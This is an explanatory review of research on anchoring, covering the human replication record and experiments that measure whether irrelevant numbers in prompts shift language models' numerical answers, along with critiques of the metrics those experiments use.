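# Do incidental numbers in prompts and training data steer the judgments of language models?

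## What counts as an incidental number and how its pull is measured

Anchoring is the drift of a numerical estimate towards a number that came up beforehand. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the standard demonstration in 1974 with a rigged wheel of fortune. Participants watched the wheel stop at a number, judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 45% when the wheel stopped at 65 and 25% when it stopped at 10, according to *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* (Onuki, Honda and Ueda, 2021).

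People ask large language models for forecasts, prices and grades. The text the models work from contains many numbers that have no bearing on the task, such as dates, question numbers and numbers in file names. If those numbers change the answers, a developer who compares two models may partly be measuring the effect of the irrelevant numbers.

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested this with a very simple case. One prompt contains only the question "What was the age of Mahatma Gandhi when he died?" In a second, the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 64" comes before the question, and in a third the number is 79. The correct answer is 78. The slot machine has nothing to do with Gandhi, so all three prompts should get the same answer, but in the six small models they tested, the answers differed slightly between prompts.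 How to interpret that difference depends on what kind of anchor the slot machine is, because researchers have used "anchoring" for several different set-ups.

### The ladder of involvement

Experiments differ in how much the respondent has to engage with the number. Respondents engage most when they answer a comparison question, as in the wheel-of-fortune study. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025), in *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*, give the generic form, which asks whether the value of A is greater or less than a, and then what the value of A is. Participants are randomly assigned a high or a low a. Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, use the comparison to guarantee that people consciously take in the anchor. The comparison also makes people treat the anchor as a possible answer, which goes well beyond taking it in. The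 resulting pull is called *standard anchoring*. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, applied the procedure to models. A model in the role of a manager has to say whether it intends to allocate more than, for instance, 87% to some purpose, and then picks a level. The control prompt is identical except that it omits the comparison question.

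*Basic anchoring* is the pull of a number that people paid attention to but never compared with the quantity they are estimating. Wilson, Houston and colleagues introduced the term in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (1996). In their first study, some students drew the number 1,930 from a bag, judged whether it was more or less than the number of physicians in the local phone book, and then estimated how many countries belong to the United Nations. Nobody had asked them to compare 1,930 with the number of member countries. Wilson and colleagues expected such a number to affect estimates only if people paid it enough attention, and they thought people notice the numbers on a clock or a keyboard too briefly for that.

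An *incidental anchor* is a number that is present but that people aren't asked to do anything with. Critcher and Gilovich (2008), in *Incidental environmental anchors*, used the number on an athlete's jersey, a product's model number, and a restaurant named either Studio 17 or Studio 97. They classed the effect they reported as a new form of basic anchoring. It deserves its own category because it has since held up much worse than other kinds of anchoring. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the study, both of which failed.

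The slot-machine sentence belongs at this level because it appears in the prompt but the model isn't asked to do anything with it. Owusu and Feldman took the wording from *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025), which traces it to Wilson and colleagues and calls it "numerical priming". That label conflates two levels, because Wilson's students were given a task to do with their number.

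In the weakest form of exposure, people see a number too briefly to notice it. In *Evidence against subliminal anchoring*, Röseler, Schütz and colleagues flashed anchors on a screen for 33 milliseconds in one experiment and 17 in another, and found no pull in either.

### Irrelevant and informative numbers

How much a number affects a respondent's answer doesn't show whether the number is evidence about the right answer. Wilson and colleagues discuss an experiment in which estate agents appraised a house higher when they had read a higher listing price. Owners don't choose listing prices at random, so an agent who gives the price some weight is using an *informative number*, one that a reasonable reader could take as evidence.

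Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, allow that informative numbers can be anchors but concentrate on uninformative ones, whose influence is clearly a bias. If respondents agree that a number is irrelevant and it still changes their answers, the shift is hard to defend as a rational use of information. They also note that people in ordinary conversation mention things because they matter, so a participant may assume that the experimenter had a reason for bringing up a number. Some researchers have therefore used numbers with plainly absurd origins, such as one built from the participant's own phone number before a question about the year of Attila's defeat. Prompts raise the same problem, since most of what precedes a question in everyday use is there to help with the answer.

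A textbook formula shows how much pull is reasonable. Suppose a respondent's own estimate is m, with variance σ² as the measure of how unsure they are, and the number a is an honest but noisy reading of the true value, with variance τ². If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate is

(1 − w) × m + w × a, where w = σ² / (σ² + τ²).

A slot machine spin carries no information about Gandhi's age, so τ² is effectively infinite, w is zero, and any pull is an error. For a listing price, w lies between 0 and 1. For someone who knows nothing about the quantity, σ² is huge, w is close to 1, and it makes sense to give an answer very close to the number.

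This last case occurs in experiments. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B on familiar facts and on invented commodities whose values it could not know. The anchors did not affect the model's answers about the facts, but they almost entirely determined its estimates for the invented commodities. Bose points out that this result is as consistent with rational use of the only available signal as it is with bias.

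Involvement and relevance can vary independently. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models a number described as the output of an unrelated random generator, along with a comparison question. The number is irrelevant, even though the model has to compare it with the answer. Other prompts attributed the same number to a reliable reference source. The difference between the two pulls, which Jhang calls source selectivity, measures how much a model distinguishes between a source worth trusting and one that isn't. It doesn't measure accuracy, because Jhang's anchors were all wrong by a factor of 1.5, and a model that knows the answer may reasonably ignore the number from either source.

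### How a number reaches a language model

A language model processes text as *tokens*, short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary; "64" may be one token and a longer number several. The *context* is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. The model uses the context to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software then picks a token, adds it to the context and repeats the process. A number in the prompt can affect the answer only by changing those probabilities.

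Owusu and Feldman measured the model's probabilities directly. They fixed nine candidate ages between 64 and 79, computed the model's probability for each one as a continuation of the prompt, averaged the log-probability over each candidate's tokens so that longer strings would not be penalized, and rescaled the results to sum to one. This method detects smaller shifts than reading the model's written answers does. A model could write "78" after all three prompts, so that a user would see no difference, and still show a shift because some probability had moved from 78 to 79.

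Training data, unlike a prompt, changes the model's weights, the billions of stored values that determine how it turns a context into probabilities. Training adjusts these weights to make the training text more probable. A *base model* has had one long round of training on a vast body of text, and it continues documents. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning on instructions paired with suitable responses, usually followed by a stage that rewards the answers people prefer, produces an *instruction-tuned* model, the kind used in chatbots.

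A number in a prompt can affect the answers given in that context, and deleting it removes any effect. A number in training data is not in the context when the model answers, but any trace it left in the weights is present in every later conversation. Its effect also takes more work to test, because an experimenter has to train two copies of a model on data that differ only in the number, rather than swap 64 for 79 in a sentence.

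A person can fail to see a number shown on a screen for 17 milliseconds. This has no simple counterpart in a language model, which processes every token in its context. A token's contribution to the result varies and may be close to zero, but that contribution is the influence the test is meant to measure, so it can't serve as independent evidence that the model noticed the number.

Huang and colleagues used an indirect measure, counting how often a model mentions the anchor in its reasoning trace, the text that some models write before they answer. If models are like people in this respect, a missing mention proves little, because Chapman and Johnson report that most of Wilson's participants denied being influenced even though they were. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes a more direct attempt, which added an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering.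 Anchoring fell on all five test questions, by an average of 0.015 on the study's bias score, but the drop was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Five questions are too few to settle much, but the decrease is surprising because, in Wilson and colleagues' account, paying attention to a number is what allows it to influence a judgment.

### The anchoring index

To compare a pull on ages with a pull on prices, one needs a measure without units. The usual one goes back to Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, and Huang and colleagues use it for models:

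anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

In an invented example, a model answers the Gandhi question many times after each slot-machine sentence, and its median answer is 71 after the 64 and 74 after the 79. The medians differ by 3 and the anchors by 15, so the index is 3/15 = 0.2. The index would be 0 for a model that ignored the anchors and 1 for one that copied them. Huang and colleagues put the usual human range at about 0.4 to 0.6, but that range is for anchors people had to compare with the answer, so it is a poor benchmark for the slot-machine numbers.

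The ideal reasoner in the formula above has an index of w, because moving the anchor by one unit moves the combined estimate by w units. So an index of 0.5 is a mistake if the anchor is random, but may be good judgment if the anchor comes from a reference work.

The index can also be negative, if estimates move away from the anchor. Huang and colleagues take the absolute value because their models moved the opposite way on a few questions. This can make noise look like an effect. When an anchor has no pull, chance makes some questions slightly positive and others slightly negative, so the average settles near zero only if the signs are kept. Their measure for the slot-machine questions, the average relative change in the answer when they add the sentence, has the same weakness, since two runs of an identical prompt would also differ a little. They require a significant t-test before they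 count a question as anchored, which reduces the effect of noise on their counts of anchored questions more than on their averages.

Some quantities span orders of magnitude, and there plain differences mislead. Suppose, again by invention, that the anchors are 100 and 10,000 and the median answers 500 and 2,000. The plain index is 1,500/9,900, or 0.15. Yet the answer quadrupled. Jhang uses logarithms instead:

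log anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high) − ln(estimate after low)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

In the same example this gives ln 4 / ln 100, about 0.30, which means that multiplying the anchor by some factor multiplies the estimate by that factor raised to the power 0.30. Jhang set the anchors at the true value times 1.5 and divided by 1.5, so the denominator is ln 2.25, about 0.81, for every question, and a question about millions counts no more than a question about dozens. Over a narrow range the log and plain scales give nearly the same result, as in the Gandhi example, which comes to 0.197 on the log scale and 0.2 on the plain one.

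Anchoring scores of this kind are better at showing whether anchors work on a set of questions than at showing how susceptible a respondent is. Weber and Röseler computed four common scores for 78 people. The anchors clearly worked on most questions, but none of the scores was consistent enough within a person to show who was more susceptible. The best had a reliability of 0.15, where 1 is perfect. With a model, experimenters can remove some of the noise by asking the same question a hundred times, as Huang and colleagues did. The result still depends on which questions they choose, so a ranking of models by their index on a few dozen items deserves some suspicion.

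### Low anchors, high anchors and a matched control

The index compares two anchored answers and leaves out the model's answer with no anchor. In the invented Gandhi example, the median answer was 71 with the low anchor and 74 with the high one. If the median without any slot machine is 73, the low anchor lowered the answer by two years and the high anchor raised it by one. If it is 78, both anchored medians are below it, so an odd sentence about gambling lowered the answers whatever number it contained, and only the three-year gap between them is due to the number. Someone who had compared only the high anchor with the question with no anchor would have seen a fall from 78 to 74 and wrongly concluded that 79 pushes answers away from itself.

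The remedy is to run both anchors and a *matched control*, which is the same prompt with the number removed or replaced by non-numeric text of equal length. Wilson and colleagues used a similar control on paper, where students in the control group drew a slip telling them to write "none" where the others wrote their number. The Gandhi study used the question alone as its control, so each shift away from it mixes the effect of the number with the effect of adding any such sentence. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) kept the slot-machine sentence and replaced the number with X's that take up the same number of tokens, with separate controls for the low and high anchors. Its main measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the nine probabilities. This registers movement in any direction, so the researchers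 had to check separately that the movement was towards the anchor.

Owusu and colleagues use multiple-choice questions, and both anchors are among the nine options the model reads. Even the control prompt with X's therefore contains the anchor as a possible answer, so the experiment measures the effect of an additional appearance of the anchor.

The placement of the anchors also matters. Jacowitz and Kahneman collected estimates from a group that saw no anchors and set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates, so that answers had room to move towards either one. Weber and Röseler, like Jhang, placed theirs at equal ratios above and below the truth, which leaves similar room on both sides only if the unanchored answers lie near the truth. The Gandhi anchors come from earlier experiments on people. A model that knows Gandhi died at 78 can move fourteen years down towards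 the low anchor but only one year up towards the high one, and the list of candidate answers also stops at 79, so this question cannot be used to test whether high numbers pull harder than low ones.

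## What was claimed about people and what survived replication

When researchers repeated human anchoring experiments with larger samples, the effect held up well for comparison questions but nearly disappeared for incidental and subliminal numbers. Many of these studies report *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

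### Numbers people compare with the answer

The wheel-of-fortune results give an anchoring index of 0.36, which is the 20-point gap between the medians divided by the 55-point gap between the anchors. In 1995, Jacowitz and Kahneman asked 156 Berkeley students to estimate 15 quantities. Some students saw no anchors, while the others first judged how each quantity compared with an anchor. On one question, the median estimate was 800 miles with no anchor, 300 after the low anchor and 1,500 after the high one.

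The first Many Labs project, in which dozens of teams ran the same short set of experiments, repeated four of these questions: the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. For the births question, people saw an anchor of either 100 or 50,000, according to *Ok Google*, a later study that used voice assistants to collect data. The project's paper, *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), covers 36 samples with 6,344 participants in all. Ten of the 13 effects replicated consistently, including anchoring.

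The Many Labs replication changed the procedure. Jacowitz and Kahneman had asked participants whether each quantity was more or less than the anchor. The Many Labs researchers instead told participants which it was, for instance that Everest is higher than 2,000 feet, and then asked for an estimate. Because such a statement is true and informative, participants may have been partly justified in moving their estimates toward the anchor. The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. The standardized effect was larger than in 1995, but the raw gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups was smaller on all four questions. The two teams calculated their effect sizes differently, and a standardized effect also grows when people's answers vary less.

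The broadest summary is *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten that pools 2,601 effect sizes from earlier studies. The average effect is 0.825 on a scale much like d, with a 95% interval from 0.765 to 0.884. It remains large after they adjust for publication bias, the tendency for studies that found an effect to be published more often than studies that didn't. But results vary between experiments far more than chance would explain, so the average doesn't predict any single result well. Incidental anchors, random numbers and anchors that measure something other than the target were all associated with smaller or null effects.

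*The Robustness of Anchoring in a Naturalistic VR‐Based Task* (2026) found the effect in virtual reality, where people's estimates moved towards the anchor even though they could gather the information they needed as they went along. The effect depends heavily on what people do with the number, so the paper goes too far in describing anchoring as a universal feature of estimation, whatever the task.

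### Social security numbers and dice

The number in a comparison question can also have no possible connection to the answer. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 MBA students six products, including a cordless keyboard and a bottle of wine. Each student said whether they would buy the product for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. The rules rewarded honest answers, and students could end up buying a product. For every product, students with higher digits offered more.

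Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. Bergman and colleagues (2010) used a very similar design in Sweden and got fairly similar results. Li and colleagues (2017) used the last two digits of phone numbers with 30 students near Beijing. They saw a positive trend for chocolates, perhaps one for a novel and none for wine, but no result was statistically significant. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) rolled two dice in front of 79 students in Los Angeles and found no effect.

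In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) had people roll a ten-sided die to generate a price between €0 and €9.90, say whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, and then give the lowest price they would accept. They wanted to test whether trading in a market would reduce anchoring, but they found no anchoring in the first place.

It is tempting to credit the dice. A person who has just rolled a number knows that it means nothing, whereas a request to write down one's social security digits may seem to have some purpose. But both dice experiments also asked for selling prices, while Ariely and colleagues asked for buying prices, so these studies can't show which difference mattered. The wheel of fortune looked random too, and it moved estimates of a fact about the United Nations. People may treat a factual question differently from a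 question about what they want, or answer more carefully when money is at stake. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* favors the second possibility, although the original students also stood to spend real money. On incentives in general, Schley and Weingarten link them to weaker anchoring, while *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered set of experiments with 1,968 people, found that they made little or no difference. (To preregister a study is to publish its plan before collecting the data.)

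Two findings count against the explanation that anchoring happens because people take the number for a hint. Chapman and Johnson (1999) ran an experiment with social security numbers in which about 34% of participants thought that the anchor was informative and that the experimenters wanted it to influence them. Anchoring should have been strongest in this group, but the correlation between anchor and answer was about four times weaker than among everyone else. People may not report their reasons accurately, but this is still the reverse of what the explanation predicts. Oppenheimer (2008) also cites an experiment in which an anchor of 558 degrees, too absurd to be taken for a hint, influenced estimates of the average temperature in San Francisco.

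The metastudy found that less diagnostic anchors, which reveal less about the answer, have weaker effects, so relevance matters somewhat. Standard anchoring probably occurs partly because people take the number as a hint, which would help explain why results with plainly random numbers are so uneven.

### Numbers people notice but do not compare

The evidence for basic anchoring comes largely from Wilson and colleagues' experiments from 1996. In the first, which had 116 students, some compared 1,930 with the number of local physicians and others compared it with the number of United Nations members. Only students who knew little about the United Nations showed an effect. Converting the correlations in the paper gives an effect among these students of roughly d = 0.8 after the comparison with United Nations members and 0.5 after the comparison with physicians, but the difference between the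 two was not reliable. Wilson and colleagues saw a weakness in their design, because people who had just compared a number with one quantity might go on to compare it with the next.

Their second study, with 549 students, removed that prompt for most participants. Each student received a sticker with an identification number between 1928 and 1935 and copied it down. Some then checked whether the ink was red or blue, and some whether the number had four digits. Others judged whether it was greater than 100, or greater than a nearby number such as 1920. A last group compared it with the number of physicians in the phone book. Everyone then estimated the number of physicians.

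The number's effect on estimates grew with the attention each task required, from about d = 0.3 for the ink color to 0.6 for the nearby number and 1.1 for the direct comparison. Wilson and colleagues had ranked checking the ink color and checking for four digits as requiring the least attention, but the first task raised estimates significantly above those of a control group without a number, while the second did not. Of the students who had seen a number, 79% said it had no effect on them, but their average estimate was 322 physicians, against 221 in the control group.

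In the third study, a supposed handwriting survey, students copied either 35 numbers or seven, each around 4,500, and then estimated how many current students at their university would get cancer within 40 years. Copying 35 numbers raised the estimates by about d = 0.4, which was barely statistically significant, and copying seven had no detectable effect. The numbers had no significant effect on answers to any of the four health questions that followed. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the answer to the cancer question had by then given people a second number to keep in mind. If so, basic anchoring may not last beyond a single question.

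Oppenheimer calls basic anchoring fragile but adds that others have replicated it several times, and cites work by Brewer and Chapman from 2002. Neither Many Labs project included it. Onuki and colleagues (2021) did not find the effect. They showed Japanese adults the number 150 or 25 in blurred type and asked them what it was, which required reading it with some care. They then asked for the average weight of Czechs in kilograms. The median estimates were 68 after the high number and 65 after the low one, a difference that could be due to chance. In a repeat with new participants, the medians were 60 after the high number and 65 after the low one. In a third experiment, about Czech men, both medians were 70.

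The third experiment also had a version that attached words to the numbers. People who read "a very heavy person 150 (kg)" gave a median estimate of 72.5, and those who read "a very light person 25 (kg)" gave 60. The words without a number produced no significant difference. So estimates shifted only when the text tied the number to body weight, and the anchoring index was still only 0.10.

Onuki and colleagues chose their group sizes to detect an effect of about d = 0.63, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Wilson and colleagues reported for the ink color. Basic anchoring may exist, but no one has yet tested it in a study as large as those on standard and incidental anchoring.

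### Numbers in a name or on a jersey

Critcher and Gilovich published studies of incidental anchors in 2008. In the first, people judged how likely a fictitious college football player was to tackle the opposing quarterback in a playoff game. They thought it more likely when his jersey number was 94 than when it was 54. In the second study, 207 people were told about a new phone called either the P97 or the P17 and predicted what share of its sales would be in the United States rather than Europe. The average prediction was 58.1% for the P97 and 51.9% for the P17 (d = 0.30). In the third study, people expected to spend more on a meal at a restaurant named Studio 97 than at one named Studio 17.

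*Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated the phone study with 6,826 people, who estimated the share of sales in their own region. The average estimate was 49.87% for the P97 and 48.98% for the P17 (d = 0.04, 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.09). Critcher and Gilovich had used pencil and paper in case the number keys on a keyboard acted as anchors, so 11 of the replication sites did the same. Among the 1,112 people at those sites, the difference was very slightly reversed (d = −0.01).

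*Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* (Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo, 2020) tested the method behind the restaurant study in three studies of price estimates and also found no statistically significant incidental anchoring. The studies did find robust standard anchoring, which makes the null result more convincing because a careless experiment would probably have missed both effects. Shanks and colleagues also pooled the earlier literature in a meta-analysis and suggested that questionable research practices, such as running several analyses and reporting the one that worked, may have produced its positive results.

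Röseler and colleagues also list a failed replication by Edmonds from 2017, and FORRT's *Seemingly incidental anchoring* counts the Shanks studies as a failed replication of another experiment, from 2014, on whether incidental numbers affect what consumers will pay. FORRT's atlas lists no attempt after 2020 to replicate Critcher and Gilovich's work. Research since then has mostly been re-analysis or work on other kinds of anchoring.

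### Numbers too brief to see

Two teams reported large anchoring effects, in small samples, from numbers that people did not consciously see. Mussweiler and Englich (2005) found the effect when people took their time (d = 0.69, 76 people across two studies), while Reitsma-van Rooijen and Daamen (2006) found it only when people had to hurry (d = 0.87, 62 people).

Röseler and colleagues preregistered a replication of each. In the first, 165 people watched a flickering string of letters that hid the number 10,000 or 40,000, and then estimated the price in euros of a middle-class car. The high-anchor group gave the lower average, about €19,400 against €24,400, but the difference was well within what chance would produce. In the second, the hidden number was 10 or 90, and 170 people estimated the probability, as a percentage, that a lung disease would return to India within a year. The high anchor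 raised estimates slightly, but not significantly, both with time pressure (d = 0.10) and without it (d = 0.23).

Many participants in the first replication worked at home, and when asked to pick out the hidden numbers they did slightly better than chance, so the anchors weren't fully subliminal. The pandemic forced part of the second replication online. But if some people did see the numbers, that should have made an effect on their judgments more likely, and neither study found one. The combined interval for the effect is about −0.21 to 0.22, which excludes effects of the original size but not small ones.

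### Small samples and selective publication

The statistics of small studies largely explain why there were so many positive results. With 207 people in two groups, a difference has to reach about d = 0.27 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true effect of a phone's name were 0.04, about 6% of such studies would reach significance by luck, and each would report an effect nearly seven times too large. If journals publish only those studies, readers see a consistent literature of moderate effects. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.04 would require about 20,000 people.

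In 2020 Kvarven and colleagues compared meta-analyses with large replications. For incidental anchoring, the meta-analysis gave d = 0.40 even after a correction for publication bias, ten times the replication's figure. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a re-analysis from June 2021, was prompted by suspected errors in how that meta-analysis had coded its studies. It recoded nearly the same studies, using from each the one test on which its claim depended. In the recoded data, smaller studies showed clearly larger effects, as one would expect if small studies were published only when they happened to find large effects. Extending this trend to a hypothetical study with no sampling error gave an estimated effect of about d = 0.08, which was not significantly different from zero.

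The re-analysis also looked at how far each significant result's p-value fell below the 0.05 limit. Real effects produce a wide spread of p-values, including many far below the limit, but these were clustered just under it. From this pattern, the re-analysis estimated that only about 6% of all tests of incidental anchoring should find a significant effect, barely more than the 5% expected by chance, whereas 73% of the published tests had found one. The p-values in the original subliminal studies look similar, at 0.041, 0.050 and 0.025.

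The corrected estimate's margin of error reaches about d = 0.3, so the correction could not have ruled out Critcher and Gilovich's result without the large replication. One study stands out from the rest. In auction data on 1,477 classic cars, a higher bid on the previous car went with a higher price for the next, with an effect of about d = 0.2. However, bidders had been watching that number closely and it was a price for a similar object, so it was much less incidental than a number on a jersey.

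### What people have to do with the number

Shanks and colleagues conclude that anchoring requires explicit thinking about the anchor. That fits the phone and restaurant results, but thinking about the number isn't quite enough. Onuki's participants thought about the number 150 for long enough to read it through a blur, and it had no detectable effect on them. Onuki and colleagues also describe an experiment by Strack and Mussweiler (1997) in which people judged whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 meters (or 25), and their estimates of its height followed the anchor. When the first question was about the gate's width instead, estimates of its height did not follow the anchor. These results fit better with Röseler and colleagues' view that people have to consider the number as a possible value of the quantity they are estimating. The main evidence against this view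 is Wilson's result with identification numbers.

Theories of anchoring differ on whether incidental numbers should affect judgments. According to *numeric priming*, a number that is active in memory comes to mind more easily when a person searches for an answer, wherever the number came from. In support, Onuki and colleagues cite a finding that an anchor of 7,300 m led to higher estimates than the same distance given as 7.3 km. Oppenheimer and colleagues proposed a looser version, in which an anchor primes a general sense of large or small, and reported that people who had drawn a long line then gave larger numerical estimates. Priming is the only main theory that gives reason to expect an effect from the number in Studio 97, so the failed replications weaken it most.

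According to the *selective accessibility* theory, people decide whether the gate is taller than 150 meters by imagining that it might be about that tall and recalling knowledge that fits, such as its size next to other monuments. That knowledge is still fresh when they estimate the height, so it biases their answer. The theory explains why a question about the gate's width does not affect estimates of its height. Its other predictions have done worse, and Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, regard the theory as refuted by studies from 2019 and 2021.

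*Insufficient adjustment* is Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation. People start at the anchor, see that it is implausible, move a step away and check again, and they stop at the first value that seems plausible. Since plausible values form a range around the truth, they stop at the near edge of it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues turned this into a formula. If each step has size s, a step takes time p and a person makes at most n steps, then after time t

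adjustment = s × (the smaller of n and t/p, rounded down).

If the anchor is 1,000 and a person adjusts downwards by 100 each second, for at most five steps, their estimate will be 800 after two seconds and 500 after five. It will stay at 500 even if the true answer is 400. The formula implies that people in a hurry should end up closer to the anchor.

Four preregistered studies with 898 people did not find this. In one of them, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after hints that the true value was above or below some number. Estimates were about 1,570 km longer after high anchors than after low ones, a very large effect, but a time limit did not significantly increase it. People under the limit took roughly half as long but did not report feeling more rushed, so they may have adjusted faster instead of stopping earlier. In the metastudy, by contrast, giving people something else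 to think about strengthened anchoring, and the overall pattern fitted adjustment better than selective accessibility. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues would drop the current version of the adjustment model but keep the general idea.

Another proposal, *scale distortion*, is that the anchor changes how people use the response scale without changing what they believe about the object. On this account, someone who has just guessed a raccoon's weight in pounds will give a lower figure in pounds for a giraffe, without thinking the giraffe is any lighter. If so, making other comparisons on the same scale between the anchor and the estimate should weaken the anchor's effect. *Anchoring without scale distortion* (2021) inserted several such comparisons, and anchoring still occurred.

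Psychologists therefore have no agreed explanation for a very reliable effect. But adjustment and selective accessibility both assume that a person has considered the number as a possible answer, so neither gives a reason to expect an effect from a number in a phone's name.

### How much the null result rules out

Individual answers in the phone replication had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, so the interval from −0.01 to 0.09 means that the P97 may have changed estimates by anywhere from −0.2 to +2 points. The numbers in the two names differ by 80, which puts the anchoring index at no more than about 0.025. Critcher and Gilovich's averages give 0.08, and standard anchoring usually gives 0.4 to 0.6. For this question, the replication therefore excludes an effect of the size they reported and, by a wide margin, anything close to standard anchoring.

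The data don't establish that the effect is exactly zero. If the true effect were 0.04, even a study with 6,826 people would fail to detect it more often than not. The original result is also compatible with an effect that small, since its interval ran from 0.02 to 0.58. Whether a shift of one or two points matters depends on what the estimate is for, and researchers need to decide that before they see the data.

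An average can also hide effects that cancel out. Wilson and colleagues note that people who suspect an influence often correct for it too strongly. Röseler and colleagues suggest this may be why incidental anchors fail, since anyone can see the number on a jersey. It would be a coincidence, though, if the people who overcorrect almost exactly balanced the people who drift toward the number, and did so again in the paper-and-pencil group.

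The bigger gap is in the kinds of number researchers have tested. The large replication used a single pair of product names, and participants didn't have to read them closely. We can learn little from it about numbers that someone has just worked with, or numbers in the same unit as the answer, such as the previous price at a car auction. Both kinds are common when people make several estimates in a row.

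## Numbers that merely stand in the prompt

The number in a phone's name had at most a tiny effect on people's estimates. Most experiments on language models instead put a number in an unrelated sentence just before the question, and several have found that it changes the answers. The clearest evidence that answers move towards the number comes from four small models. Larger models' answers changed less often, but the study that found this did not measure the direction of the changes.

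### How often an irrelevant number changes the answer

Huang and colleagues built a benchmark, SynAnchors, with 40 questions that follow an irrelevant number and 60 that follow a comparison question. In the first set, for example, "The slot machine stopped on 114" precedes a question about a pelican's weight in kilograms. Another question follows a sentence about 514 phone notifications and asks by how many centimeters the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter. The benchmark lists 15 as the true answer. The model DeepSeek-R1 drafted the questions, and human annotators kept those whose answers common models were unlikely to have memorized.

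Each model answered each of these questions 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it. Huang and colleagues paired the answers and counted a question as affected if the paired answers differed by more than 20% on average and the difference was significant on a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. They asked each comparison question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, and counted it as affected if the difference was significant and the anchoring index was above 0.4.

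| Model | Irrelevant number: questions affected | Irrelevant number: average relative change | Comparison question: questions affected | Comparison question: anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 61.1% | 0.540 | 50.0% | 0.500 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 67.5% | 0.623 | 47.7% | 0.618 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 36.8% | 0.299 | 58.6% | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.0% | 0.233 | 43.3% | 0.463 |
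| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 34.2% | 0.230 | 63.0% | 0.606 |
| Falcon3-7B-Instruct | 45.0% | 0.332 | 38.5% | 0.389 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29.0% | 0.270 | 38.3% | 0.394 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.0% | 0.164 | 48.3% | 0.475 |
| GPT-4o | 12.8% | 0.114 | 36.7% | 0.340 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking mode) | 5.0% | 0.080 | 33.3% | 0.321 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.0% | 0.112 | 31.7% | 0.278 |

Qwen3's comparison results use 30 samples per question instead of 100. Some of the smaller models often gave no usable number, and Huang and colleagues dropped any question with too few usable answers.

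The irrelevant number affected most questions in the two smallest models, which have 0.5 and 1 billion weights. It affected 29% to 45% of questions in the models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and 5% to 15% in GPT-4o and the two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The share varied less across models for comparison questions, and the anchor affected about a third of these even in the reasoning models.

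Huang and colleagues conclude that irrelevant numbers are weaker anchors than comparisons. In three of the eleven models, though, the irrelevant number affected a larger share of questions than the comparison did, but the two shares are based on different measures. Suppose a model's typical answer about the Eiffel Tower rises from 15 cm to just over 18 cm after the sentence about 514 notifications. The question can count as affected because the answer changed by more than 20%. But the answer moved less than 1% of the way to 514, and an index of 0.01 would be far too small for a comparison question to count. The conclusion is still reasonable for the stronger models, because far fewer questions passed even this lenient test.

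### A measure that ignores direction

The average relative change, which Huang and colleagues call relative error, is

relative error = average of |answer with the sentence − answer without it| / answer without it

Like the absolute anchoring index, this measure ignores direction and counts random variation as change. For example, a model might answer a question with 60 half the time and 90 half the time, whether or not the prompt includes the sentence about the slot machine. When the answers are paired at random, half the pairs match and add nothing to the average. In a quarter of the pairs the answer goes from 60 to 90, a change of 0.5, and in another quarter it goes from 90 to 60, a change of 0.33. The average is (0.5 + 0.33) / 4, or about 0.21, so the question exceeds the 20% threshold even though the sentence had no effect.

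The same happens with less artificial answers. Huang and colleagues removed the highest and lowest 15% of values before their calculations. Even then, if a model's answers follow a bell curve, random variation alone reaches the threshold once their standard deviation is about 30% of the average. Small models' answers probably vary that much on questions chosen to be unfamiliar. Relative change falls from 0.62 to 0.08 down the table, but part of this fall may be because better models give steadier answers, rather than because they are better at ignoring the number.

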